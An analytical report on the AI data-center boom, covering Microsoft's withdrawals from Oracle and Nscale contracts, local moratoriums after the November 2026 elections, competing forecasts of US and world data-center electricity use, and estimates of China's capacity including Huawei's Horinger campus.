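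### Microsoft's contracts with Oracle and the neoclouds

On November 6, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was winding down a deal to rent AI computing from Oracle. The deal did not involve Abilene. Oracle had announced it in 2023 as a way to run the AI features of Microsoft's Bing search engine, according to Reuters' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*. Microsoft declined to renew the contract and had been switching off the rented machines for months because their older Nvidia chips no longer suited its needs.

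Microsoft's talks to rent over $3 billion of cloud capacity from Oracle had also collapsed in June, reportedly because Oracle would not add a security certification that the US government requires. A source told Business Insider that Microsoft was "shopping for capacity everywhere" at the time, according to Techzine. Oracle called the account inaccurate, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s talks to lease Oracle cloud capacity have collapsed, report says*.

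Microsoft has also been leaving projects run by neoclouds. The table shows its withdrawals from deals with Nscale, a British neocloud, alongside the Oracle contract. It draws on the Reuters and 聯合新聞網 accounts, Mehraj's *Microsoft tightens oversight of neocloud data center projects*, and Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Reportedly Steps Back From Renewing Data Center Contract With Nvidia-Backed Nscale*.

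| What Microsoft gave up | Size | Reported reason | Who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, expired contract for Bing | Not disclosed | Outdated chips | Not reported |
| Nscale, option to expand in Ward County, Texas | Over 240 MW | Long wait for grid approval | Figure AI took part |
| Nscale, data center in Loughton, England | About $3 billion | Grid connection delayed into the 2030s | Not reported |
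| Nscale, tentative agreement in West Virginia | 1.35 GW | Microsoft doubted the project could go ahead | Not reported |

Only the Oracle contract was for computers that Microsoft was already using. In the Nscale cases, the reported problem was that the capacity would arrive late or not at all. Other evidence also points to delays. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that delayed GPU contracts were affecting the company's cloud growth, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Microsoft* (2026). ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* reported that an October 21 satellite image showed no generators or cooling equipment at a Texas building that the neocloud IREN is constructing for Microsoft.

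The reported reasons do not rule out weaker demand, because a company that needed less computing would probably drop its latest and riskiest projects first. But Microsoft's total commitments to neoclouds rose from $60 billion to $80 billion in a year, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей*, and Anthropic and Google were also buying more from neoclouds.

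More neocloud projects may fail even if demand holds up. Higher interest rates have made investors doubt that these companies can carry their debts, and shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN roughly halved in the month to early November. The research firm Gartner expects 80% of neoclouds to merge or close by the end of 2030. Nscale is especially exposed because Microsoft accounts for about 42% of its $103 billion in contracts.

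### Projects that local opposition stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, counts 48 projects worth $156 billion that local opposition blocked or stalled in 2025. Developers canceled 25 projects that year, up from six in 2024, and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. A developer who loses a zoning vote may still have customers waiting, so these cases are better evidence of where companies can build than of how much computing they want.

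The counts can mislead because "stalled" projects may still go ahead, and as developers propose more sites, communities will reject more of them even if the rejection rate stays the same. The $156 billion is also spread over several years of construction. Lichtenberg compares it with one year's capex to get a share of 8–20%, which overstates the effect.

SemiAnalysis's argument that most canceled projects existed only on paper also applies here. In Delhi Township, Michigan, for example, the developer Lighthouse Sustainability proposed a campus of up to 1 GW costing more than $10 billion, and the township board voted 6–0 against it three days later. Lighthouse had not yet applied to rezone the land, according to WOWO's *Michigan township votes unanimously against proposed $10 billion data center*. A single proposal like this could add $10 billion to a total of blocked investment.

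Better-funded projects often survive opposition. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began there weeks later. If opposition mostly stops projects without money or tenants, SemiAnalysis is right that losing them barely affects building today. But some of the abandoned projects might have become real sites by 2029 or 2030, and that loss wouldn't appear in current construction figures.

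### Moratoriums and the November 2026 elections

By May 2026, legislators in more than a dozen states had proposed moratoriums on data-center construction. A Maine bill to block new sites above 20 MW until late 2027 had reached the governor, and Prince George's County, Maryland, had already paused all data-center development.

The November elections gave the movement against data centers much more power. Democrats took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose positions Data Center Watch examined, 32 support stronger regulation and 12 support bans or moratoriums, according to Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* reported the next day that voters also approved 37 local measures restricting data centers.

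Estimates of how much planned capacity the pauses would affect vary widely. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counts 158.6 GW in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause, including 88.4 GW in Texas. Gordon Johnson of the investment adviser GLJ Research told CBS News that the Texas election result could stall 13 GW. Rystad Energy expects a new Texas pause to delay only about 3 GW if it lasts until September 2027.

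Cleanview counts everything developers have planned in those states, while Rystad estimates how much of the capacity it expects to be built would be delayed. Only 16% of that expected capacity still needs approval. If the pauses lasted another year, Rystad would expect 170 GW to be installed nationally at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, and most of the delayed capacity to open by the end of 2030. Rystad's forecast assumes that governors will replace the pauses with rules. Cleanview also expects this, because the new governors promised temporary halts, not bans.

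The new financial rules may have a larger effect on the number of cancellations. From January, Virginia will require large customers to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. That is up to $750 million for a 500 MW site, whereas Texas charges a minimum of $100,000 to study a request. Developers without tenants will struggle to post that much, so cancellations should rise in 2027 regardless of demand. Once such rules are in place, a company that gives up a contract will lose far more money, so its decision will be better evidence that it needs less computing.

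### Vacancy, sublets, rents and lease totals

If demand weakened across the market, tenants would compete less for space, and this would show up in four other kinds of data.

Vacancy, the share of finished space that nobody has leased, was 1% at the end of 2025, according to JLL. In CBRE's primary markets, net absorption in the first half of 2026 almost matched the new space that opened, so the amount of empty space barely changed. However, vacancy lags demand because a hall that a tenant has leased but not filled normally counts as occupied. Capacity under construction in the United States also grew by 48% between December and June, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures in The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). If demand fell now, much of that space would reach the market with fewer tenants to fill it.

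Sublets should appear earlier, because a tenant with too much space will look for someone to share the rent. The public evidence consists of individual cases, and the closest to a sublet is Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic now uses. SpaceXAI built it for its own models, so letting a rival use it suggests that SpaceXAI had spare computing capacity, but also that Anthropic was short of it. Many sublet offers with no takers, or with takers only at a steep discount, would be a much stronger sign of slowing demand.

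Data-center rents are mostly private, so the best recent price evidence comes from computing capacity. Oracle said in September that customers were paying 20% more than before for GPU capacity whose contracts had come up for renewal that quarter, according to Exame's *Microsoft encerra gradualmente acordo de nuvem para IA com Oracle* (2026). Most of those chips were at least four years old. Older chips normally lose value as faster ones arrive, so a price increase suggests a shortage. But the figure covers one quarter at one company with an interest in reassuring investors, and Oracle did not say whether it includes the machines Microsoft gave up. A fall in the price of new chips would be a clearer warning of slowing demand than a fall for old ones, which could just be obsolete.

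The five hyperscalers' total uncommenced leases are still rising and reached $1.3 trillion in the autumn filings. According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft stopped signing new leases in mid-2024, but investors did not hear of a pullback until TD Cowen's report in February 2025. If all five companies stopped signing now, the total in their quarterly filings would fall as landlords handed over finished buildings.

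## Estimates of electricity use by AI data centers

Forecasts of electricity use by all US data centers in 2030 range from 380 to 843 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a million megawatt-hours). That is 9% to 20% of the electricity the whole country used in 2025.

### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

A site's load factor is the average power it draws divided by the maximum available. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

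electricity in TWh a year = capacity in GW × 8.76 × load factor

A 1 GW data center therefore uses about 4.4 TWh a year at a load factor of 0.5 and 7.9 TWh at 0.9.

The "maximum available" power in a load factor can mean the site's facility power or the size of its grid connection. Suppose a campus draws 500 MW on average, could draw 700 MW with everything running, and has a 1 GW connection. Its load factor is 71% based on facility power and 50% based on the connection. Epoch AI's estimate of 60–80% and the 50% in the most detailed US study could therefore describe the same site. That study, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government laboratory. It applies the 50% to grid connections because operators reserve extra capacity for backup and maintenance.

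Forecasts can rank differently in gigawatts than in terawatt-hours because gigawatt figures can measure different things. LBNL forecasts 649 TWh for 2030, which it converts into 148 GW of grid connections. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, has a highest scenario of only 94 GW (EPRI 2026). But that scenario corresponds to about 790 TWh, which implies a load factor of 0.96, so EPRI's gigawatts must be close to average power. LBNL's forecast works out to an average of 74 GW and, in terawatt-hours, is 18% below EPRI's highest scenario.

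### Four ways to make an estimate

| Method | Main assumption | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply chips shipped by their power and use | Buyers install the chips and use them as much as the analyst expects | Too high if chips go abroad or sit unused, too low if they work harder than expected |
| Extrapolate past consumption | Growth continues at its recent rate | Too high before a slowdown, too low before an acceleration |
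| Add up utilities' forecasts | Every project is real and appears once | Too high |
| Cap growth by the supply of chips or equipment | Factories expand no faster than expected, and customers use all they make | Too low if factories expand faster, too high if demand is weak |

LBNL counts chips. Smith and colleagues take market researchers' figures for shipments, work out how many servers the chips will fill and assume that each AI server runs for five years. They multiply the servers in use by their average power, add storage and networking equipment, and multiply the total by PUE. For average power they use this formula:

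average power = power when working × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

Utilization is a server's workload over the year as a share of its maximum. LBNL assumes 80% for training AI models. For inference (running finished models for users), it assumes utilization will rise to 20% by 2030. The table applies the formula to 1 GW of AI servers and assumes, for illustration, that a working server draws 80% of its rated power.

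| What the servers do | Utilization | Idle power, share of rating | Average draw | Electricity a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 20% | 680 MW | 6.0 TWh |
| Inference, LBNL's main case | 20% | 20% | 320 MW | 2.8 TWh |
| Inference, LBNL's high case | 30% | 30% | 450 MW | 3.9 TWh |

The evidence for the inference rows is limited. The previous edition of LBNL's report assumed 40% utilization, but several industry experts told the researchers that the true figure was much lower, because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours. The 20% figure for idle power comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some experts suspect that idle power reaches 50% in commercial use, where operators keep idle servers ready to respond quickly.

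Chip counts are also uncertain. Between successive editions of the market data, forecasts of AI chip shipments for 2030 fell by as much as half, while recent forecasts of revenue rose, because manufacturers are selling fewer, more powerful chips. LBNL also assumes that every custom AI chip, such as Google's, goes to a US site, although Google rents out some of its chips in Taiwan and the Netherlands. This assumption raises the US estimate.

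Extrapolations of data-center electricity use depend on which year's growth rate the analyst chooses. LBNL estimates that US data centers used 14% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. If that rate continued, they would use 421 TWh in 2030. LBNL expects 29% growth in 2026, and if that rate continued, they would use 837 TWh in 2030.

Adding up utilities' figures can overstate how much electricity data centers will use. PJM expects data centers to add 30 GW to its peak by 2030, and ERCOT's top class of projects totals 66.4 GW. At a load factor of 0.5, the two together would use 422 TWh a year, or 92% of the growth that LBNL expects nationwide between 2024 and 2030. That would leave very little for Georgia, Arizona, Louisiana and everywhere else. ERCOT's class includes some sites that already run and some that are not data centers, and others will open late or fill slowly. Totals that include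 early requests overstate growth even more because some requests are duplicates.

Another estimate starts from limits on hardware supply. Analysts estimate that factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. If that limit lasted until 2030, the world could add 125 GW in five years. At a load factor of 0.5 and a PUE of 1.14, those servers would use about 620 TWh a year. Adding that to data-center consumption in 2025 would give a world total of about 1,110 TWh, without accounting for retired machines or growth in ordinary computing.

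### The leading estimates

The best-known world figures for data-center electricity use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and projects 950 TWh for 2030. By November the agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected 1,000 TWh for 2030, according to Asianet Newsable. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts that data centers will use 7% of the world's electricity in 2035. For the United States, EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) builds three scenarios from each state's operating, unfinished and announced sites.

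| Source | What it covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World, all data centers | 415 TWh | 485 TWh | 950 TWh, then 1,000 TWh | Server shipments |
| IEA | World, AI-focused sites only | | About 150 TWh | About 465 TWh | Server shipments |
| BloombergNEF | World, all data centers | | | 2,354 TWh in 2035 | Consultancy forecast |
| Smith and colleagues (LBNL) | US, all data centers | 192 TWh | 234 TWh | 649 TWh (521–843) | Server shipments |
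| Smith and colleagues (LBNL) | US, AI servers only, without cooling | | | 357 TWh | Server shipments |
| EPRI | US, all data centers | 177–192 TWh | | 380–790 TWh | Projects by state |

Only two rows cover AI alone. AI-focused sites account for about half of the IEA's 950 TWh forecast, so a headline that attributes the whole total to AI roughly doubles AI's electricity use. The estimates also differ on cryptocurrency mining, which EPRI includes in its capacity figures and LBNL leaves out.

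### Where the spread comes from

The largest gaps, such as the one between 380 and 2,354 TWh, arise because the estimates cover different places and years. The IEA's path from 485 to 1,000 TWh requires growth of about 16% a year. Reaching BloombergNEF's 2035 total from there would require about 19% a year, so the two forecasts are closer than they look, although BloombergNEF's still requires growth to speed up.

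Estimates for the United States in 2030 differ most in how many planned projects they assume will be built. EPRI's lowest scenario assumes that most of the sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning will be fully running by then, according to the American Public Power Association. Electricity use is 410 TWh higher in EPRI's highest scenario.

LBNL changed one assumption at a time, which makes it possible to rank the other causes.

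| Change to LBNL's assumptions | US use in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 649 TWh | |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh | −71 TWh |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh | +15 TWh |
| AI servers last four years, not five | 590 TWh | −59 TWh |
| Inference servers work harder and draw more when idle | 782 TWh | +133 TWh |
| All assumptions at their lowest | 521 TWh | −128 TWh |
| All assumptions at their highest | 843 TWh | +194 TWh |

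The inference assumptions matter most. Changing them raises estimated electricity use by 133 TWh for the same buildings and chips, so tracking construction could not reveal an error in them. In the row for server lifetimes, LBNL holds shipments constant, so early failures leave fewer servers running. If owners replaced the failed servers, electricity use would hardly fall.

The two forecasts differ more as percentages than in TWh because they use different national totals. LBNL's 649 TWh is 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, while EPRI's 790 TWh is 17%. LBNL assumes that demand outside data centers grows by 24% in six years, bringing the national total to about 5,500 TWh. EPRI's figures imply a total of roughly 4,200 to 4,600 TWh. LBNL's 649 TWh would be 14–15% of that smaller total.

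### One forecast with another's assumptions

The IEA and LBNL both count server shipments, but in early 2025 the IEA forecast about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030, about 220 TWh less than LBNL's current forecast. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments. Replacing the IEA's US figure with LBNL's raises the IEA's world total from 945 to about 1,160 TWh.

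The two forecasts conflict. The United States used an estimated 46% of the world's data-center electricity in 2024. If LBNL's US forecast and the IEA's latest world forecast of 1,000 TWh are both right, that share will reach 65% by 2030. US consumption would more than triple while the rest of the world's grew by less than 60%. That could happen, but more likely one of the totals is wrong.

The choice of load factor has an even larger effect. TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* reports that the IEA counts about 120 GW of data centers worldwide and expects another 120 GW before 2030. The table holds capacity at the combined 240 GW and varies only the load factor.

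| Load factor | Source of the assumption | World use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Implied by the IEA's 1,000 TWh | 1,000 TWh |
| 0.50 | LBNL, for grid connections | 1,051 TWh |
| 0.60 | Epoch AI's lower figure | 1,261 TWh |
| 0.80 | Epoch AI's upper figure | 1,682 TWh |

For the world, the lower half of that range is more plausible, because the 240 GW includes ordinary data centers and halls that are still filling up. The higher factors suit a single AI campus that trains models around the clock. Multiplying a national total of gigawatts by 0.8 or 0.9 treats every site as a training campus and tends to overstate electricity use.

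### The forecasts of 1999 and 2016

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in Forbes that computers and the internet would use half of US electricity within about a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at LBNL checked the underlying estimates device by device and concluded that they overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold. In 2024, data centers used 4.7% of US electricity.

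Data centers' electricity use barely grew for much of the 2010s, although computing expanded enormously. Operators moved work from small server rooms into large clouds, ran several jobs on each server and used less energy for cooling. LBNL's 2016 study projected that demand would stay flat, according to *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, an anonymous annotated comparison of the laboratory's studies. Instead, US data centers' use rose from 60–80 TWh around 2017 to about 150–200 TWh by 2023.

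Huber and Mills's forecast was too high because they started from a wrong figure for consumption at the time, and the 2016 study's forecast was too low because it came too early to account for AI servers. Koomey's position has changed with the evidence. He coauthored *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which projected that US consumption would at least nearly double by 2028.

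### Whether today's forecasts are too high again

Efficiency gains are the best reason to expect another overestimate. The IEA finds that the energy an AI system needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If every conventional internet search became a simple AI text query, those queries would use under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centers use now.

Low utilization also leaves room for the kind of saving that kept data centers' electricity use flat in the 2010s. Under the assumptions above, two inference servers at 20% utilization together draw 64% of one server's rated power. One server at 40% would do the same work and draw 44%, almost a third less. Whether electricity use falls depends on whether companies then buy fewer servers or find more work for the ones they have.

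So far they have found more work. The IEA says that generating video, reasoning and carrying out multi-step tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. Some of the savings of the 2010s are hard to repeat. The average PUE at US sites with AI equipment is already about 1.15 by LBNL's estimate, so removing all the overhead would save only 13% of their electricity. EPRI's Tom Wilson said that a much more efficient server would have to spread very quickly to affect power demand much by 2028, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

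The comparison with 1999 is weakest on current consumption. Estimates for the US now differ by less than 10% rather than by a factor of eight, though LBNL and EPRI may share some of their data. Companies have also bought the chips and put up many of the buildings, so a forecast for 2027 or 2028 is unlikely to be several times too high. A forecast for 2035 could be, because nobody has yet ordered most of the machines that would use the power.

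### What consumption in 2025 and 2026 shows

Ireland publishes separate metered figures for data centers' electricity use, but no official US series does. The closest US measure is electricity sales to commercial customers, a group that also includes shops and offices. These sales reached 1,503 TWh in 2025, and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects 1,557 TWh in 2026, according to CNA's *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). The table compares the growth in those sales with LBNL's estimates for data centers alone. Its 2025 figure for sales uses the 2.9% growth rate in Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

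| Increase over the previous year | All commercial customers | Data centers, by LBNL's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 42 TWh | 42 TWh |
| 2026 | 54 TWh (forecast) | 68 TWh |

If LBNL is right about 2025, data centers accounted for all the growth in commercial sales. For 2026, its estimate of data-center growth exceeds the expected growth of the whole commercial sector by 14 TWh. On-site generation, which does not appear in sales, may explain part of the gap. Another 2 to 3 GW of it would cover the gap, and Colossus 2 alone had about 1.3 GW in May. Some data centers may also count as industrial customers, and other commercial buildings may be using less electricity. If these factors don't explain the gap, LBNL's estimate for 2026 is too high.

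Weather could skew the comparison in the other direction, because any of the 54 TWh used for air-conditioning in shops and offices would leave less for data centers. The EIA attributes the record national consumption it expects in 2026 to hot summer temperatures as well as commercial demand, whereas press accounts mostly credit AI, as Infobae's *Estados Unidos batirá en 2026 su tercer récord seguido de consumo* (2026) points out.

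Even so, the sales figures make some older forecasts look low. According to Energy Central, EPRI's 2024 higher-growth scenario rose from 152 TWh in 2023 to 403 TWh in 2030, which implies about 201 TWh in 2025. To pass that level, data centers would have needed about a fifth of the growth in commercial sales if they used 192 TWh in 2024, or more than half if they used 177 TWh. EPRI has since raised its projections by about 60%, mainly because developers announced and started many more projects. The bottom of its new range, 380 TWh, is close to the top of the old one.

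LBNL's previous forecast has held up better. It gave a range of 325–580 TWh for 2028, according to Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*, and LBNL now forecasts 464 TWh. But its revised estimate for 2024 fell at the low end of its earlier range for that year, mainly because chip shipments in 2023 and 2024 were smaller than the market data had shown.

The IEA reports that global data-center electricity use grew 17% in 2025, matching its projections. This only weakly supports the projections, because the 2025 figure is itself an estimate. The growth is consistent with the IEA's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, which projected 945 TWh for 2030, or average growth of about 15% a year from 2024.

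Regional forecasts can go wrong much faster than national ones. After Governor Abbott's intervention in August 2026, the EIA cut its forecast of 2027 growth in Texas's electricity load from 14% to 6%, according to Infobae. A national forecast based on chip counts would not need to change nearly as much, because companies can install the same chips in another state.

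## China's data centers and the reports of idle ones

China has more data-center capacity than any country except the United States, but outsiders have much less evidence about it. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) published SemiAnalysis's first building-by-building count of China's data centers in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. They put delivered capacity at more than 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026, and noted that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. News reports since early 2025 have described much of the country's newest computing capacity as unused.

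### What analysts use instead of leases and permits

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it. It is private, so it does not publish quarterly notes on future leases as Microsoft and Meta do. The landlords GDS and VNET are listed in the US and signed 1.3 GW of large orders in the first half of 2026. But Everlyn and colleagues estimate that these two won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed from 2024 onward, and several of the largest landlords have never gone public.

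Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu publish accounts. Their combined capital spending was $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. That was about two-fifths of what Alphabet alone spent in the third quarter.

China has few counterparts to the permit portals and utility queues that analysts search in the United States, so analysts rely on other records, each incomplete in a different way.

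| Evidence | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Government tenders | Purchases by the state telecom companies, which own a third of national capacity | What private companies buy |
| Planning and completion notices | A local notice in September 2026 that a Huawei building had passed a completion step | When the servers arrive |
| Official totals | Computing capacity by province | How much of it is in use |
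| Company statements and job advertisements | An opening at the AI company DeepSeek for a data-center engineer in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | The size and date of the site |
| Satellite images | Cooling towers with moving fans | Which chips are inside |

SemiAnalysis combined such sources for more than 1,000 facilities and sells the results, so outsiders can't check the 24 GW site by site. The figure counts buildings that developers have delivered, including vacant ones, but Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes the 24 GW as operating. The article also combines about 20 GW of projects with dates and 30 GW that companies have only announced into one 50 GW total.

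### Standard racks and exaflops

Chinese authorities measure data-center space in standard racks, each of which represents 2.5 kW of IT power, whatever the size of the cabinet. A single Nvidia GB200 rack therefore counts as more than 40 standard racks, and SemiAnalysis's 24 GW would be about 9.6 million. The unit measures power reasonably well, but it does not distinguish AI halls from ordinary ones.

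Officials measure computing capacity in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations a second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that. An exaflop figure means little without the precision, which is how many bits (binary digits) the chip uses for each number. Scientific simulations often need 32 or 64 bits, while AI models mostly run on 16 or 8. A chip has special circuits for low-precision work, so halving the precision can far more than double its speed. The table uses Nvidia's ratings for the H100.

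| Precision | One H100, trillion operations a second | H100s needed for 300 exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 | 4.5 million |
| 16-bit | 989 | 303,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 152,000 |

Depending on the numerical precision, "300 exaflops" could describe any of three fleets, the largest 30 times the size of the smallest, and Chinese totals mix precisions. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives the national target for 2025 as 300 exaflops at 32 bits. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives an official count of 788 exaflops in June 2025, but at 16 bits. That count corresponds to about 800,000 H100s, which would provide only about 53 exaflops at 32 bits. Comparing the two published figures without converting them would wrongly suggest that China had reached 2.6 times its target six months early.

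The same problem affects a widely cited sign of overbuilding. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) compares a 2025 goal of 105 exaflops for AI with more than 750 exaflops of planned projects. The goal is exactly 35% of the 32-bit target of 300 exaflops, so it is probably a share of that target. If the projects' developers used 16-bit figures, the plans exceed the goal by much less than sevenfold.

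Epoch AI and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* avoid this by converting everything to H100-equivalents at 8 bits. But an H100-equivalent is also a peak rating, so a chip still in its box has the same rating as one in use.

### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Most of China's internet users and companies are in the east, while much of its spare land, wind and sunshine is in the north and west. In early 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to move data processing to where the energy is. It named eight national hubs. Four serve large populations: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze delta, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia.

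The program divides work by how quickly users need an answer. Eastern hubs handle tasks such as controlling driverless vehicles, while western hubs store data and train AI models. More than half of China's data-center projects are now in the north and northwest, according to BloombergNEF data reported by Inc. Russia. BloombergNEF expects those regions to hold about a third of working capacity by 2030.

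The program is now as much about electricity as computing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that the five-year plan for 2026–2030 treats computing as a load that can absorb surplus wind and solar power, partly through direct lines from generators to data centers. New projects in the hubs must cover more than 80% of their annual electricity use with renewable energy, but they can do so by buying certificates.

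Low power prices are Ulanqab's main attraction for builders. Industrial power costs about 0.36 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour there and about 0.80 yuan in Beijing, according to Világgazdaság. Ulanqab has fewer than two million people but 89 data centers running or planned, and companies have committed to about 15 GW there. That is more than 60% of the capacity SemiAnalysis counts as delivered in all of China, so the commitments are more comparable to American announcements than to built capacity.

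Accounts differ on how easily these sites get power. Everlyn and colleagues describe China as largely free of power constraints and say developers routinely deliver 100 MW in under 12 months. BloombergNEF reports that in some regions connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it. Both may be right, because a national surplus of electricity doesn't help a site whose local power lines are too weak.

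### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Horinger, outside Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has 62 data-center projects at various stages, according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). Some belong to state banks. The AI campus that outsiders have studied most closely belongs to Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates each building from seven high-resolution satellite images and other records.

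| Building | Running from | IT power added | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 MW | Moving fans |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 MW | Moving fans, parked cars |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 MW | Moving fans |
| 2 | December 2026, estimated | 46 MW | Completion notice, plus three months to install servers |
| 6 | February 2028, estimated | 135 MW | Shell under construction |

The first three buildings add up to the 170 MW that Epoch now gives for the site, and all five add up to the 351 MW it projects for early 2028. The satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so moving fan blades leave colored ghosts in a still image. The first three dates are the days when the satellite passed over, and each building may have started running weeks earlier. For instance, Building 4 still had a crane over it in an image from March 2026, and Epoch's next image, from May, shows its fans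 turning.

The capacity figures come from Epoch's cooling model, which *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies to two of the campus's three zones. The paper leaves out the third, where nearly identical buildings have few cooling towers and so probably hold ordinary servers. The model gives 286 MW for Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 together, but the table gives 216 MW because Epoch multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the share of racks reportedly occupied across the Horinger area. The satellite-based estimate therefore depends on a local occupancy rate, and if Huawei fills its own halls more completely than its neighbors do, 170 MW is too low.

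Epoch also checked the estimate against the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW), according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. If 304 MW is the supply for the whole site, it would support about 217 to 253 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. That range would fit the lower figure for the four buildings better than the 286 MW figure.

Images cannot show which chips a building holds, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each one holds what Huawei was selling four months before it opened. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. At about 0.76 H100-equivalents per 910C, the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The site's 910Cs would be 11% of all those Huawei had sold by the end of March, a large but believable share for one of its main sites.

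SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the leader, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity, which puts Horinger at 7% of the leader's capacity, or 3% to 12% across the interval. Colossus 2's IT power, 1,246 MW, is only about seven times Horinger's, so comparing the two countries in gigawatts makes China look about twice as close as it is. Power also overstates Horinger's projected growth by 2028, when its power more than doubles but its computing capacity grows by 74%.

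Official figures provide a rough check on Epoch's estimate for Huawei. Authorities put AI computing across the whole Horinger area at 146 exaflops, though the published account doesn't give the precision. Epoch estimates that Huawei's campus alone has 160 exaflops at 8-bit precision, or about 80 at 16-bit. One campus can't exceed the area that contains it, so the official total is probably a 16-bit figure, and Huawei would account for slightly over half of it. The interval around Epoch's estimate is too wide to rule out other combinations of precision and Huawei's share.

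Epoch AI's $6.4 billion cost figure for the site is less reliable than the power figure. It works out to $38 billion per gigawatt, the same as Epoch's estimate elsewhere, even though building in Inner Mongolia is cheaper and Chinese chips are priced differently from Nvidia's.

Horinger may not be China's largest AI site. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye concluded that VNET's campus in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu, in eastern China, were likely to match or slightly exceed it.

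### What "completed" meant at two gigawatt sites

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing an unnamed source, that the AI company Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) had finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) reports that Z.AI's shares jumped 37%. Later accounts, including *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026), agree that only part of the site was running. SBS's *중국 AI 기업 즈푸, 자국산 반도체로 데이터센터 완공* reports that neither the investment nor the location was public, so outsiders could not look for the buildings in satellite images.

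Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2* reports at least 10,000 chips at the site and notes that their share of the planned total is unknown. That share can be estimated from Epoch's figures for Horinger, where 113,000 chips use 170 MW of IT power, or 1.5 kW each including networking and other equipment. At that rate, 10,000 chips need 15 MW. At a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, a 1 GW site could run roughly 475,000 to 555,000 chips. Xataka puts Huawei's planned production for all of 2026 at about 600,000 910Cs.

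Z.AI therefore cannot have filled a gigawatt site by July unless it took most of Huawei's output for a year. "Completed" most likely meant that the buildings, or the power supply, were ready for up to 1 GW. Even that is uncertain, because a September account of Bloomberg's reporting described Z.AI as still building a site of at least 1 GW in northern or northwestern China, which may or may not be the same site.

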